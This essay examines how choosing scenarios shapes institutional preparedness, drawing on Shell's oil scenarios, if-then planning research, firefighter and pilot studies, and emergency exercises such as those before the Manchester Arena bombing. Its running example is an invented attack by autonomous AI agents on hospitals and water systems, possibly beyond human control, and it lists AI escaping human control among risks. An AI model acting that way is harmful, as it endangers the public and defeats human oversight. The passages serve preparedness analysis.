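# How the choice of scenarios shapes institutional preparedness for transformative technology

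## What are scenarios, and what does it mean to prepare for one?

Scenario planning means preparing for the future by working through several descriptions of how events could unfold, without relying on any one of them. American military strategists developed it in the 1950s, oil companies took it up around 1970, and governments now use versions of it for pandemics, floods, wars and, more recently, the failure or misuse of artificial intelligence. Nobody can work through every possible future, so each user picks a few. This choice, called scenario selection, affects what people have rehearsed and bought by the time something happens.

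### Scenario, forecast, plan, exercise

People often use these four words loosely, so it helps to apply them all to one example, a large cyberattack by AI agents. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. The details of the example are invented.

A scenario of the attack is a story that explains how one event leads to the next. For example, late on a Friday, several thousand copies of an AI agent, running on rented servers, start exploiting a flaw in software that hospitals and water companies share. When defenders block one route, the agents find another. Nobody claims responsibility, and nobody can tell whether a human is still in charge of the agents. By Sunday, two cities are running their water treatment by hand. The story comes without a probability, and nobody has to believe it will come true. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) described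 a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged".

A forecast is a claim about how likely an event is, such as a 5% chance that AI agents will cut off an essential service to more than a million people before the end of 2028. In 2029, anyone can check whether this happened, but the forecast doesn't help a hospital respond on the night it loses the service.

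A plan specifies which actions to take under which conditions. For example, if two water companies report the same intrusion within an hour, the duty officer at the national cyber agency phones the firm that rents out the servers used in the intrusion and asks it to suspend the accounts. If that hasn't worked after four hours, a named minister decides whether to disconnect the water companies from the internet. A playbook is a plan like this for a particular kind of crisis, with the steps, roles and powers written out.

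An exercise lets people practice responding to a scenario. In the inexpensive version, called a tabletop exercise, participants talk through their decisions as a facilitator describes events. They might soon discover, for example, that the server firm's emergency number reaches its sales office.

An agency can have one of these without the others. But every plan assumes some scenario, even if its drafters never wrote one down. The plan above assumes that the phones work and that the agents run on servers whose owner can switch them off. If the agents run on hijacked home computers, there is no account to suspend.

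### Precomputed responses and preparedness

A precomputed response is one that somebody worked out before the event and stored as a habit, rule, plan or playbook. The word "precomputed" comes from computing, where a programmer can calculate a table of answers in advance so that the machine only has to look one up. Precomputed responses let people act quickly when thinking is slow and mistakes do a lot of damage, but somebody has to guess beforehand which questions will come up.

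Preparedness includes the ability to carry out such responses, and to act sensibly when none of them fits. For the Friday night attack, this requires people who can read server logs and an official with the legal power to order the disconnection, all available at three in the morning. It also requires backups that the agents cannot reach, and an engineer at the AI company who will answer the phone because she has met the caller before. A playbook can list all of this even if none of it exists, so counting documents is a poor way to measure preparedness.

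### From nuclear war to oil

Herman Kahn joined the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force, in 1947. He studied a war that nobody had ever fought, so his work called for theory over experience, according to Farsight's *The Eccentric World of Herman Kahn*. *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017) describes an archived 1957 RAND survey in which Kahn and a colleague, Irwin Mann, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Mathematics can handle statistical uncertainty, which concerns random fluctuation. It cannot remove "real uncertainty", which comes from differences in people's assumptions and objectives, such as how they weigh civilian against military lives.

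Kahn used scenarios to address the second problem. Each scenario had to explain how a given situation might come about, step by step, and what each actor could do at each step to prevent it, divert it or help it along. According to *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014), Kahn used alternative paths to a nuclear war to convince the Air Force that some outcomes were much worse than others, and he did not need probabilities to do so. This is possibilistic thinking, which means reasoning from what could happen and how bad it would be, without estimating how likely it is.

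The method reached business through the Hudson Institute, the think tank that Kahn founded in 1961. Planners from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell attended its seminars. Pierre Wack, an economist, and Ted Newland, a Shell veteran, led the effort to replace the computer-driven planning system that Shell had used since 1965. The system planned six years ahead, and Wack (1985) recalls in *Scenarios* that it assumed a world of "more of the same".

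The first scenarios from Shell's planners, in 1971, described four internally consistent futures for oil, but top managers could not think of anything to do with them. So the planners went back and studied the oil-producing countries one at a time. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, and Iran's reserves would start to shrink, so neither had much reason to keep raising production to meet Western demand. Pierre Wack, one of the planners, called facts like these "predetermined elements", meaning things that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have yet to arrive. For example, heavy rain on the upper Ganges leads to a flood in Benares about a week later.

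The next set of scenarios, which Wack's team presented in September 1972, had two families. In the first, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when the price agreement with the producers came up for renegotiation. The second assumed there would be enough oil. One scenario in the second family became known as the "three-miracles" scenario because it needed three very unlikely things at once: huge discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to deplete their reserves to suit their customers, and no war, accident or surge in demand during years with no spare capacity. It was meant to show managers what they would have to believe to carry on as before, which a forecast would not have done.

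In October 1973 war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled.

### How much of the Shell story is documented?

Shell's own anniversary book claims that the company's decision makers "were mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". This story has done much to promote scenario planning to other organisations, so it matters how much of it is true.

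Shell's surviving scenario books show that its planners described a supply crisis driven by the producers before one happened. The planners got the date wrong by about two years, and they also got the price wrong. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) reports that even the highest-priced scenario in the January 1973 book, "Energy Crisis", had oil at only $6.15 a barrel. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, recalls about fifty years later that he had privately told the company's chairman to expect $10 to $12, and says events proved him right.

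It is harder to establish whether the scenarios changed what Shell did. Wack concedes that in the months after the presentations, no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. He had good reason to give a higher figure, so this is one of the more believable numbers in the story, but it is still an interested party's estimate.

Fosbrook questions whether the scenarios improved Shell's strategy or finances. Only insiders have had access to the company's internal material, and insiders also organised and paid for the one public collection. Two articles by Shell staff from 1979 and 1980 discuss the scenarios without mentioning Wack. The story of Wack as a mystic who foresaw the crisis owes much to business journalism from 1989 onwards. Andersson (2021) adds in *Ghost in a Shell* that Shell paid the people who wrote its official corporate history.

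Turnbull (2022), in *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, thinks this scepticism goes a little too far. Wack's papers show that his work influenced the company, and British government archives suggest that scenario thinking affected how Edward Heath's government handled the crisis. But Turnbull notes that other oil companies were also warning governments of shortages. The historian Madureira credits three men with guessing that the crisis was coming, and one of them, James Akins, was an American official, not a Shell employee. Close attention to what the oil producers wanted may have mattered more than the scenario format.

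The popular version of the Shell story tends to omit a failure. Jefferson traces Shell's costly purchase of half a nuclear reactor business in 1973 to the scenario work of 1971, which had imagined a large shift from oil to coal and nuclear power. Shell left the business in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Shell had thought about roughly the right crisis, and some of its managers acted on that thinking. We can't tell how much this helped, because there was no otherwise identical company that entered 1973 without scenarios. Shell's claim is also about mental preparation, which may not change decisions, since a manager can accept that a crisis is coming and still order the tankers.

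### Why somebody has to choose

Go back to the cyberattack and count what the planner does not know. Who started it? Is anyone still in control? What are the agents attacking, how fast do they spread, and where do they run? Do the phones work? How long does it last, how many countries does it reach, what do the attackers want, and what does the public believe is happening? That is ten factors. Give each of them five possible values. The first, for example, could be a state, a criminal gang, a lone individual, a company by accident, or an agent acting on its own. The number of distinct attacks is then 5 multiplied by itself ten times:

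5^10 = 9,765,625

An institution that rehearsed one of these combinations every day would need more than 26,000 years to rehearse them all. Real institutions rehearse a handful, and five exercises would cover only one combination in about two million.

Published work on AI has the same problem. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI risk, reviews several attempts to build AI scenarios systematically. One of them, by Kilian and colleagues, uses 14 factors, which produce 15,116,544 combinations. In another, Hua and Belfield examine how well European competition law would work under different paths of AI development. Even with only 486 combinations, they mostly consider the factors one at a time.

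Examining factors separately can miss problems that arise when they interact. A cyber agency may cope with an attack at night because the duty officer is on call, and with a daytime attack on the phone network because everyone is in the building. But if the phone network is attacked at night, nobody can reach the duty officer.

The raw count exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many combinations are impossible and many others call for the same response. Planners have methods for cutting the number down, but they have to judge what matters when they decide which futures call for the same response. They make the same kind of judgement when they list the factors, and any factor nobody thought of is left out of the count. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a critic complained in E&E News' *An oil giant predicted future warming — but missed the virus* that Shell's scenario team had come to focus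 on climate change and had missed the threat a pandemic posed to oil demand. Another critic pointed out that Shell's scenarios did not include public ownership of the oil industry, an option that an oil company might leave out because of its own interests.

Better software can't raise the number of scenarios very far either, because the audience can only use a few. Wilkinson and Kupers (2013), in *Living in the Futures*, describe how Shell began with six or seven scenarios in a set and cut them to three, but managers then tended to pick the middle one as the best guess. From 1989, Shell normally used two.

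An institution can't avoid the choice by having no scenarios, because it still orders equipment and trains staff for some future, usually one much like the present. Shell's old planning system was also a choice of scenario, although it didn't look like one.

### Why transformative technology makes the choice harder

Transformative technology is technology that could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Advanced AI is the leading candidate, and planners preparing for it lack several of the aids they usually rely on.

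Planners can sometimes use a record of past cases. An engineer deciding how high to build a flood wall, for example, can look at a century of river levels. Such a record is a start, though *The critical role of history in scenario thinking* (Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright, 2016) warns that it can mislead, because events rarely repeat exactly and some things happen that have never happened before. Forecasters ordinarily begin the same way, by asking how often similar events have occurred. For many of the largest questions about AI, Convergence Analysis points out, there are no similar events to count, and Kahn had the same problem with nuclear war.

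Kahn knew roughly what the bombs could do, but AI capabilities change so quickly that a scenario can be out of date before it is rehearsed. A team might design an exercise in spring around agents that need hours to find a software flaw, and run it in autumn when agents need minutes. The resulting plan, with its one-hour and four-hour triggers, would then be for the wrong attack. Guessing future capabilities is risky too. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) observes that the history of the field shows how badly people predict which tasks will be easy for machines.

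Experts disagree about the future of AI. In a large survey of AI researchers that Convergence Analysis cites, answers varied widely and shifted with the wording of the question. A forecasting tournament asked specialists and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, to try to persuade each other about the risk that AI causes human extinction. After months of debate, neither side had moved much, and the specialists' estimates were still much higher. When experts cannot agree on the probabilities of the outcomes, or on what the outcomes are, planners call the situation deep uncertainty.

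The second kind of disagreement, over which harms belong on the list, may be worse for anyone choosing scenarios. Some researchers worry most about people who misuse AI, others about accidents, competition between companies or states, or systems that escape human control. The Friday night cyberattack could fall under any of these, depending on who or what started it. It may hardly qualify for someone concerned about human extinction, since, as Convergence Analysis notes, even a massive cyberattack would not directly threaten humanity's future. It might do so indirectly, by weakening society's ability to handle the next crisis, or it might reduce the danger by serving as a warning. A hospital administrator would rehearse the attack to protect patients, while a researcher who studies extinction might spend the time on something else. There is no data on past frequencies that could show either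 of them to be wrong.

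## How does a person prepare a response in advance, and when does it fail?

The duty officer in the cyberattack example follows a rule: if two water companies report the same intrusion within an hour, phone the firm that rents out the servers. Psychologists call a personal plan of the form "if situation X arises, then I will do Y" an implementation intention. Peter Gollwitzer introduced the term in 1993 to distinguish such plans from goal intentions, which name only the result a person wants, such as keeping the water running. Some AI developers now word their safety commitments in the same if-then form. Researchers have run hundreds of tests of how if-then plans affect the people who make them, so these plans are a good source of evidence on how useful it is to prepare a response in advance.

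### What the "if" and the "then" each do

A person forms the plan by choosing a situation they expect to meet and an action that would serve the goal, then linking the two in a sentence.

Naming the situation makes it easier to recall, so the person notices it sooner. In *Goal Implementation*, Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer describe an experiment in which students had to redeem a coupon while walking through a cafeteria to the exit, a walk on which people notice very little. Before setting off, the students took a test of how fast they recognised words. Those who had made an if-then plan for the errand were quicker to recognise words connected with the planned spot, and more of them redeemed the coupon. Their faster recognition statistically accounted for the higher redemption rate.

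The "then" half of the plan starts the action with little deliberation. In another experiment, people pressed a button whenever a number appeared on a screen and held back when a letter appeared, all while doing a second task. Some had also planned to press especially fast for the number 3. They did, and the difficulty of the second task made no difference. People who have to think about a response slow down when busy, so those who had planned theirs beforehand were apparently not thinking much about it. A habit works in a similar way but takes many repetitions to build, whereas a plan can be made in one sentence.

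This is why Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer recommend such plans for emergency-room staff, soldiers and police officers, who may have no time to weigh options. But people who care little about the goal gain little from planning, and when experimenters told participants they no longer needed to reach a goal, the plan's effect disappeared.

The situation also has to be recognisable. A duty officer who is told "If things get serious, escalate" doesn't know what to look out for.

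### How much do if-then plans help?

Psychologists usually report the size of such effects as d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals typically vary:

d = (average with a plan − average without a plan) / standard deviation

A d of 0 means the plan made no difference. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.65 means about 74% of the people with a plan did better than the average person without one, compared with 50% if the plan had no effect.

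The figure of 0.65 comes from Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, which pooled 94 independent tests. Most of these compared planners with people who already had the same goal, so the figure measures what the plan added. By Cohen's standard labels for effect sizes, it is medium to large.

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) repeated the analysis with 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was something people thought, felt or did. Effects on behaviour, which emergency plans aim to change, were at the bottom of that range. The average across all outcomes was 0.36, according to a summary of the paper in The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*.

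Even that may be too high, because researchers are more likely to publish studies that found an effect. Sheeran and his co-authors corrected for this in two ways. Trim-and-fill checks whether small studies with weak results seem to be missing and adds estimates for them. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis combines many assumptions about how results get selected for publication. The table gives both corrected figures. Its last column is calculated from d using the bell-curve assumption.

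| Estimate | Tests | d | Planners who do better than the average non-planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006, all outcomes | 94 | 0.65 | 74% |
| 2025, all outcomes | 642 | 0.36 | 64% |
| 2025, behaviour only | 301 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 2025, all outcomes, trim-and-fill | 642 | 0.35 | 64% |
| 2025, all outcomes, robust Bayesian | 642 | 0.15 | 56% |

The two corrections differ a lot, and the choice between them depends partly on how skewed one thinks the literature is. Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers, reports that even the stricter method found very strong evidence of some effect. So if-then plans probably help, but the 0.65 figure that people still quote is outdated, because its authors have since cut it by almost half.

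Field trials also suggest that planning helps people follow through. Before Pennsylvania's 2008 presidential primary, callers asked registered Democrats when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would be doing beforehand. In a trial with 287,228 voters, turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to get these calls and 42.9% among those assigned to get none. Many people in the first group never answered the phone, and the estimated effect on those who did was 4.1 percentage points. A much smaller English study found a far larger effect. Of the women who planned when, where and how to book a cervical screening, 92% went to one, compared with 69% of the others. But the women in the study were already keen to go, and half of those sent the questionnaire never returned it.

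Planning seems to help less with repeated behaviour than with a single action. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* describes a trial in which some of 877 gym members chose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. Unlike the voting and screening studies, the trial found no benefit from planning. A crisis plan is more like a plan to vote than a gym routine because it has to work once, but voters know the date in advance and crisis planners usually don't.

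Rehearsing a plan may make it more effective, which matters to people who run exercises. By Chou's account of the 642 tests, plans that people had rehearsed at least once had an effect of 0.45, against 0.33 for unrehearsed plans. This compares different studies, which may have differed in other ways too, so rehearsal may not explain the whole difference.

### What a plan makes people miss

A plan that draws attention to one situation takes attention away from others. Parks-Stamm, Gollwitzer and Gabriele Oettingen asked people to listen to a story and type the first letter of every five-letter word they heard. They told everyone that "Laura" and "mouse" would come up often. Half the participants made if-then plans for those two words, which accounted for half of the five-letter words in the story. The planners caught "Laura" and "mouse" more often than the other participants did, but missed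 more of the other five-letter words.

The duty officer could make the same mistake. Her plan for this kind of attack names water companies, so if the first reports come from three hospitals, she may recognize the attack more slowly than a colleague who had only been told to watch for attacks on essential services.

The drawback of planning seems to come from noticing the situation, not from carrying out the response. In a second version of the experiment, people counted the letters in every word that began with D, so the words were easy to spot and the counting was the hard part. Those who had plans for "Danny" and "dragon" did better on those two words and no worse on the others.

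People can also stick with a bad plan for too long. In a maze experiment, researchers told participants that a green arrow would mark shortcuts, and some participants planned to press a button quickly whenever they saw one. The arrow was right only 30% of the time. Participants with this plan were slower to stop following the arrow than those who only had the goal of finding the shortest route. The difference disappeared when the experimenter told participants outright that they were failing.

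A plan can even stop someone from taking an opportunity they have seen. Participants in another study had to fill in a questionnaire at the end of the session, and some made an if-then plan for doing so. Partway through, the computer appeared to crash, and the experimenter said a technician would need about five minutes to fix it, which was enough time for the questionnaire. Among those with only the goal, 57% used the break to fill it in, compared with 34% of the planners. Nearly everyone said afterwards that they had noticed the chance, but 38% thought the experimenter would not want them to take it. Among the rest, the two groups behaved alike. The planners held back because they felt bound by what they had agreed to, not because planning had made their thinking inflexible.

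The wording of a plan can reduce some of this rigidity. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen studied people whose chosen strategy went badly. Some had planned to switch strategy if they got disappointing feedback, and they switched even when things had started to improve. Others had planned to stop and think about how the strategy was going, and they took the improvement into account. So an if-then plan can automate the decision to reconsider, which helps because people rarely think to reconsider unprompted in an emergency.

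There is far less research on the drawbacks of preparing a response in advance than on the benefits. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) remarked that hardly anyone had studied the drawbacks, and Parks-Stamm and Gollwitzer still call for more work on rigidity. The letter and maze tasks used in the experiments are also very different from the work in a water company's control room.

### How experts act without a plan

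Experienced people often respond quickly to situations they never wrote a plan for. In the 1980s, the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues interviewed fire commanders about their hardest decisions. Mostly, the commanders had looked at the fire and known what to do, without comparing options as the researchers had expected them to.

Klein's explanation is the recognition-primed decision model. An expert sees a situation as an example of a familiar kind, and this brings several things to mind together: which details matter, what should happen next, what is realistic to aim for, and what people usually do. The expert then runs the usual action through in imagination. If it works there, the expert does it. If it nearly works, the expert adjusts it, and if it fails, the expert tries the next most usual action. The aim is to find the first option that will do, since by the time anyone had found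 the best one the house would have burnt down. (Imagining an event can also make it seem likelier, but that is a separate effect.)

The model also allows for the expert to misjudge what kind of situation they are in. In Klein's best-known case, a lieutenant led a crew into a house with what looked like an ordinary kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but it did not die down as expected. The living room was also too hot for such a small fire, and too quiet. The lieutenant could not explain any of this but ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor gave way. The main fire was in a basement the lieutenant had not known about.

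The lieutenant had no response prepared for a hidden basement fire, but had a precise idea of how a kitchen fire behaves from years of ordinary fires, and this one behaved differently. Someone with only the rule "if there is a kitchen fire, spray it" would have kept spraying.

Much of this evidence consists of experts' memories of their own decisions, and people are not always right about why they did something. In a 2009 paper, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, agreed that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with clear feedback. Firefighters meet both conditions, but nobody has had long practice fighting large attacks by AI agents. Someone who has spent twenty years on human hackers may mistake the Friday night attack for an ordinary extortion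 attempt and wait for a ransom note that never comes.

### Two experiments with airline pilots

Transfer is the degree to which practicing one situation improves performance in a different one. Airlines have good reason to study it because they cannot rehearse every emergency, even though they rehearse more thoroughly than almost anyone. Pilots must pass regular checks, which by regulation follow standard scenarios, so they have a fair idea of what will go wrong during a check.

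Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested how well this training carries over to unfamiliar situations. They put 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and gave them emergencies they had all trained for, including a stall, in which the wings stop producing enough lift. Sometimes an emergency unfolded as it had in training, and sometimes it unfolded in an unfamiliar way. The pilots responded well and much alike in the familiar cases, but they often struggled in the unfamiliar ones, and their responses varied widely.

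The pilots had just shown that they knew how to recover from a stall, but their training had not required them to work out that they were in one. In the terms used above, they had practised the "then" far more than the "if".

All the pilots in the experiment had been through much the same training, so it does not show whether different training would have helped. Annemarie Landman and colleagues (2018) tested that in a simulator in Delft. They divided 20 airline pilots into two groups of ten and had them fly a light aircraft with two propellers, a type largely unfamiliar to them.

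When one engine on such an aircraft loses power, the other pulls the nose round and rolls the aircraft to one side. The pilot holds it straight with the rudder on the tail and the ailerons on the wings, but these need fast-moving air to work. Below about 80 knots, they can no longer counter the good engine at high power. Adding power is a natural reaction when the aircraft gets too slow, but here it makes the turning and rolling worse.

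Both groups practised the same three problems in 14 short runs, which took about half an hour of flying. The predictable group learned before each set of runs what would fail and how to respond, then repeated the same problem. On takeoffs, they also knew when the engine would fail. The varied group knew only that something would fail, and got the explanation after their first attempt. The researchers also mixed up the order of this group's problems and changed details such as the timing, the wind and which engine failed.

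The pilots then took the test at a different airport, in a crosswind. During takeoff the right engine slowly lost more than half its power. The left engine faltered briefly, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with a failed engine and with a failed rudder, but they had not practised handling both at once or landing in that condition.

Nine of the ten pilots in the varied group landed on the runway, compared with two in the predictable group. Four others in the predictable group came down somewhere else, and four lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group felt the ailerons stop working and added power. As the pilots slowed to 80 knots, the predictable group averaged 56% of full throttle on the good engine, compared with 19% in the varied group.

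Participants in the varied group seem to have better understood how speed, power and control affect one another, and they rated the events as easier to understand. They were not significantly faster at naming what had failed.

This is a big difference for half an hour of practice, but there were only ten pilots in each group. The test came soon after the practice, so nobody knows whether the advantage would have lasted a month, let alone until a real engine failure years later. Three pilots in the varied group had also lost aileron control during practice and may have learned from the fright, although the difference between the groups remained significant without them. The researchers made the training both more varied and less predictable, so the result does not show which of the two changes helped.

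The pilots also faced a surprise unrelated to engines or rudders. After takeoff, the airspeed indicator began to read too low. The groups did not differ significantly on this problem. Among pilots who worked it out, the varied group took 118 seconds on average and the other group took 136. With nine usable times per group, this difference could easily be chance, but the study was also too small to rule out a useful benefit (d was about 0.55). The firm result is that variety helped when the new problem shared an underlying principle with the practised ones. It is still unclear whether variety makes people better at handling surprises in general.

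The group with varied training took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor who judged the sessions by how smoothly they ran would have preferred the other group's training. Asking the pilots would not have corrected this preference, since both groups enjoyed their sessions about equally.

### From people to institutions

None of these studies tested a ministry or a company. The 2015 review *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* says that if-then plans help groups as well as individuals, but an experimental group is very different from an agency with several departments and a legal team.

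The effect sizes do not carry over to institutions. A d of 0.36 is measured relative to the variation among individuals, and a single country's cyber agency offers no similar spread to compare against. The explanation for the effect does not carry over either. A person can act on a plan quickly because the same person notices the situation and responds to it. In an agency, one person reads the report, another decides whether it meets the condition in the playbook, and a third has the authority to act. Each of them has to think, and any of them may be unavailable.

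The drawbacks of preparing a response in advance may carry over from individuals to institutions more than the benefits do, though this is a guess based on how institutions work, not an experimental result. A playbook that names water companies affects which reports the agency collects and who gets woken up, so it can narrow attention without relying on anyone's memory. Officials probably also feel more obliged to follow the plan than people in the questionnaire study did, because those people worried about annoying an experimenter, while an official who departs from an approved plan may have to explain it to a public inquiry.

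Unlike a pilot on a bad approach, agencies often have hours to respond and can ask for advice. They can use some of that time to check whether the plan is working. In the cyberattack plan, they do this by bringing in a minister after four hours without success. This is much like the plan to stop and think, provided the minister asks what is going on and does not just approve the next step.

The lesson from Delft is harder to apply to exercises about AI agents. The researchers knew which principle the pilots needed, because the physics of a failed engine is well understood, so they could vary everything else. Someone designing these exercises has to guess the principle. Suppose an agency runs five exercises with different targets, attackers and times of day, but in all five the agents run on rented servers that their owner can switch off. Despite the variety, the staff would learn from every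 exercise that the way to stop an attack is to phone the owner.

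## How does an institution store a rehearsed response, and do exercises help?

A person who has made an if-then plan can remember it, but an agency can't rely on its staff's memories, because the people who rehearsed the plan take holidays, get promoted and leave. The agency keeps only the parts of the plan it has stored elsewhere.

In the cyberattack example, the playbook records only the order of the phone calls. The rest of the response depends on a statute, a stockpile of backup machines, a few employees who can read server logs, and the duty officer knowing an engineer at the AI company. If the legislature never passed the statute, the minister can only make requests. The machines age, and the duty officer loses the contact when either person changes jobs.

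### Organisations act through routines they already have

In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) proposed treating government actions as the output of large organisations that follow standard procedures. He thought most people hid how governments work by explaining their actions as if one person had weighed the options and chosen. Hundreds of people can act together reliably only if each knows their part beforehand. In American football, for example, the quarterback calls a play the team has already learned, so the eleven players don't each do what they think best.

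On this view, what a government does on a given day depends mainly on routines its organisations have already set up. Leaders choose among these routines and make small changes to them. China's leaders could decide to enter the Korean War in 1950 only because they had an army with the equipment, training and transport to get there.

Exercises can give leaders more options. When President Kennedy's advisers discussed invading Cuba in 1962, the US Navy had long since scheduled an exercise in which Marines would land on the island of Vieques and liberate it. Allison notes that the Navy could simply have landed them in Cuba instead.

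Allison calls these claims tendencies, and accepts that organisations learn gradually and sometimes change sharply after a crisis. In *Rethinking Allison's Models*, Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of his models and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. The argument here needs only a weak version of Allison's claims, namely that in the middle of the night an agency can rarely do something that nobody has equipped, trained or authorised it to do.

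An institution can also lose that ability while its written plans stay the same. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief in the United States, lost about 17% of its workforce in fiscal 2025, according to Government Executive's *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (2026). It had not assessed how this would affect its disaster work. Its playbooks presumably did not change, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned in *FEMA Workforce* (2026) that the cuts and the lack of planning may affect FEMA's readiness.

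### From an exercise to a change

People who attend an exercise remember it, but the institution changes only if somebody carries the lesson through several more steps. Once the scenario's problem has exposed a weakness, an after-action report describes it, a named person takes responsibility for fixing it, somebody pays for the fix, and a second exercise tests whether it works. FEMA publishes a template that combines the report with an improvement plan, and ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program* (2026), a US health department index, recommends the template for tracking corrections.

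The agency will have learned from the emergency number that reached the server firm's sales office if the report gives one official until March to collect a night-time number from each of the twenty largest firms, and another official rings them all at 3 a.m. in April. Nothing will happen if the report just recommends "better liaison with hosting providers".

In May 2016, the emergency services in Greater Manchester held an exercise called Winchester Accord, which rehearsed a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. In the exercise, firefighters arrived an hour and a half late. The police found that the Force Duty Officer, the police inspector in charge of the first response, had more jobs than one person could do, but they did not go on to fix this.

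On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports the public inquiry's finding that within 26 minutes the duty officer was struggling to fill all his roles and others could hardly reach him by phone. Firefighters took more than two hours to arrive, according to The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry*.

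Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on earlier exercises that could have lightened the duty officer's load. It had held more than a hundred relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. According to ASIS International, the inquiry also found that some of the agencies had no system for making sure their staff learned from exercises. Winchester Accord was a well-chosen scenario, and a better one would not have helped, because it had already exposed a problem that turned up again almost unchanged a year later. Taking jobs away from the duty officer probably means having other trained people on shift every night, which an exercise budget doesn't pay for.

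FEMA has had trouble with the later steps too. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2012) recommended that FEMA standardise how it handled corrective actions and confirm each completed action through an exercise or a real event. Eight years later, GAO found that FEMA had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019 and had no formal way to track the corrections.

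Hospitals may do little better. *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events* (Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach, 2022) examined 22 published accounts of mass-casualty exercises. Nine mentioned no changes that the organisers had made or planned. Some hospitals may have made changes without writing about them, but Ledbury and colleagues suspect that the exercise often becomes the goal because it takes so much work to put on.

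Losses at each step add up quickly. There are five handovers between the scenario and the retest. If each succeeds 80% of the time, and independently of the others, the share of lessons that make it all the way is

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33

or about a third. The 80% is invented, and after reading about Manchester it looks generous.

### What studies of exercises measure

Researchers often evaluate training on four levels, named after Donald Kirkpatrick: whether participants liked the training, whether they learned anything, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. For a hospital exercise, improved results would mean that more patients lived.

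Pek, Quah and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters*, sorted 20 studies this way, a few of which measured more than one level. All 20 were observational, so researchers had not randomly assigned responders to take part or not.

| Level | What the researchers measured | Studies (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction | How participants felt about the exercise, including their confidence | 7 |
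| Learning | Knowledge, skills, or whether people followed the protocols in the exercise | 15 |
| Behaviour | What responders did in a real emergency | 1 |
| Results | What happened to the casualties in a real emergency | 1 |

The last two rows describe the same study, of a school shooting in Colorado that happened six months after an exercise. This is the only one of the 20 studies that contains evidence about a real emergency.

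The larger and older review, *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (Skryabina, Reedy and colleagues, 2017), covers 86 studies, about three quarters of them American. Exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence straight afterwards and helped organisations find gaps in their plans. Only a few of the studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, and the review could not establish whether the gains lasted.

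Newer reviews have done little to change this. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, still call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research. Ten of the 15 studies they reviewed evaluated a single exercise, and in many of them the advice came from the people who had designed the exercise. Baxter, Ahmed and Lee (2026), in *Hospital preparedness exercises for paediatric mass casualty incidents*, found 17 studies of exercises involving children, again all observational. The risk of bias was high to very high, and they concluded that the evidence could not support definitive recommendations.

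Participants' confidence after an exercise is weak evidence that they would perform better in an emergency. After a pandemic exercise described in *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic*, more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that "we are better prepared for a future health emergency". They may be right, but staff who had written a useless plan and enjoyed discussing it would probably agree too. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave the exercises their lowest marks for identifying key gaps. That low score is worrying because exercises are supposed to lead to change by finding gaps.

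### The hospitals in Manchester

The Arena bombing gave researchers a rare chance to study a real response soon after a rehearsal. Two months earlier, Greater Manchester's health services had held a tabletop exercise for commanders, called Elsa, and a real-time exercise, called Socrates, with 187 simulated casualties from a bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport. Both tested a new plan that fixed in advance how many injured people each hospital would take.

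The plan was still a draft on the night of the bombing. Managers used it anyway because the Socrates exercise had given them confidence in it, and ambulance controllers did not have to phone around for beds. Staff had also fixed some basic problems with the blood supply in the weeks between the exercise and the bombing. One responder panicked for a couple of minutes, then found the action card listing the role's tasks and started setting up the control room.

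These details come from *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020), which draws on interviews with 21 responders and a survey of 86, nearly all of them from Manchester. Of those surveyed, 36 had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. Those who had taken part rated their own training higher, at 3.61 on average against 3.06. They rated their own response at 4.06 against 3.94, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of 18 such comparisons, only the one about their own training showed a clear difference.

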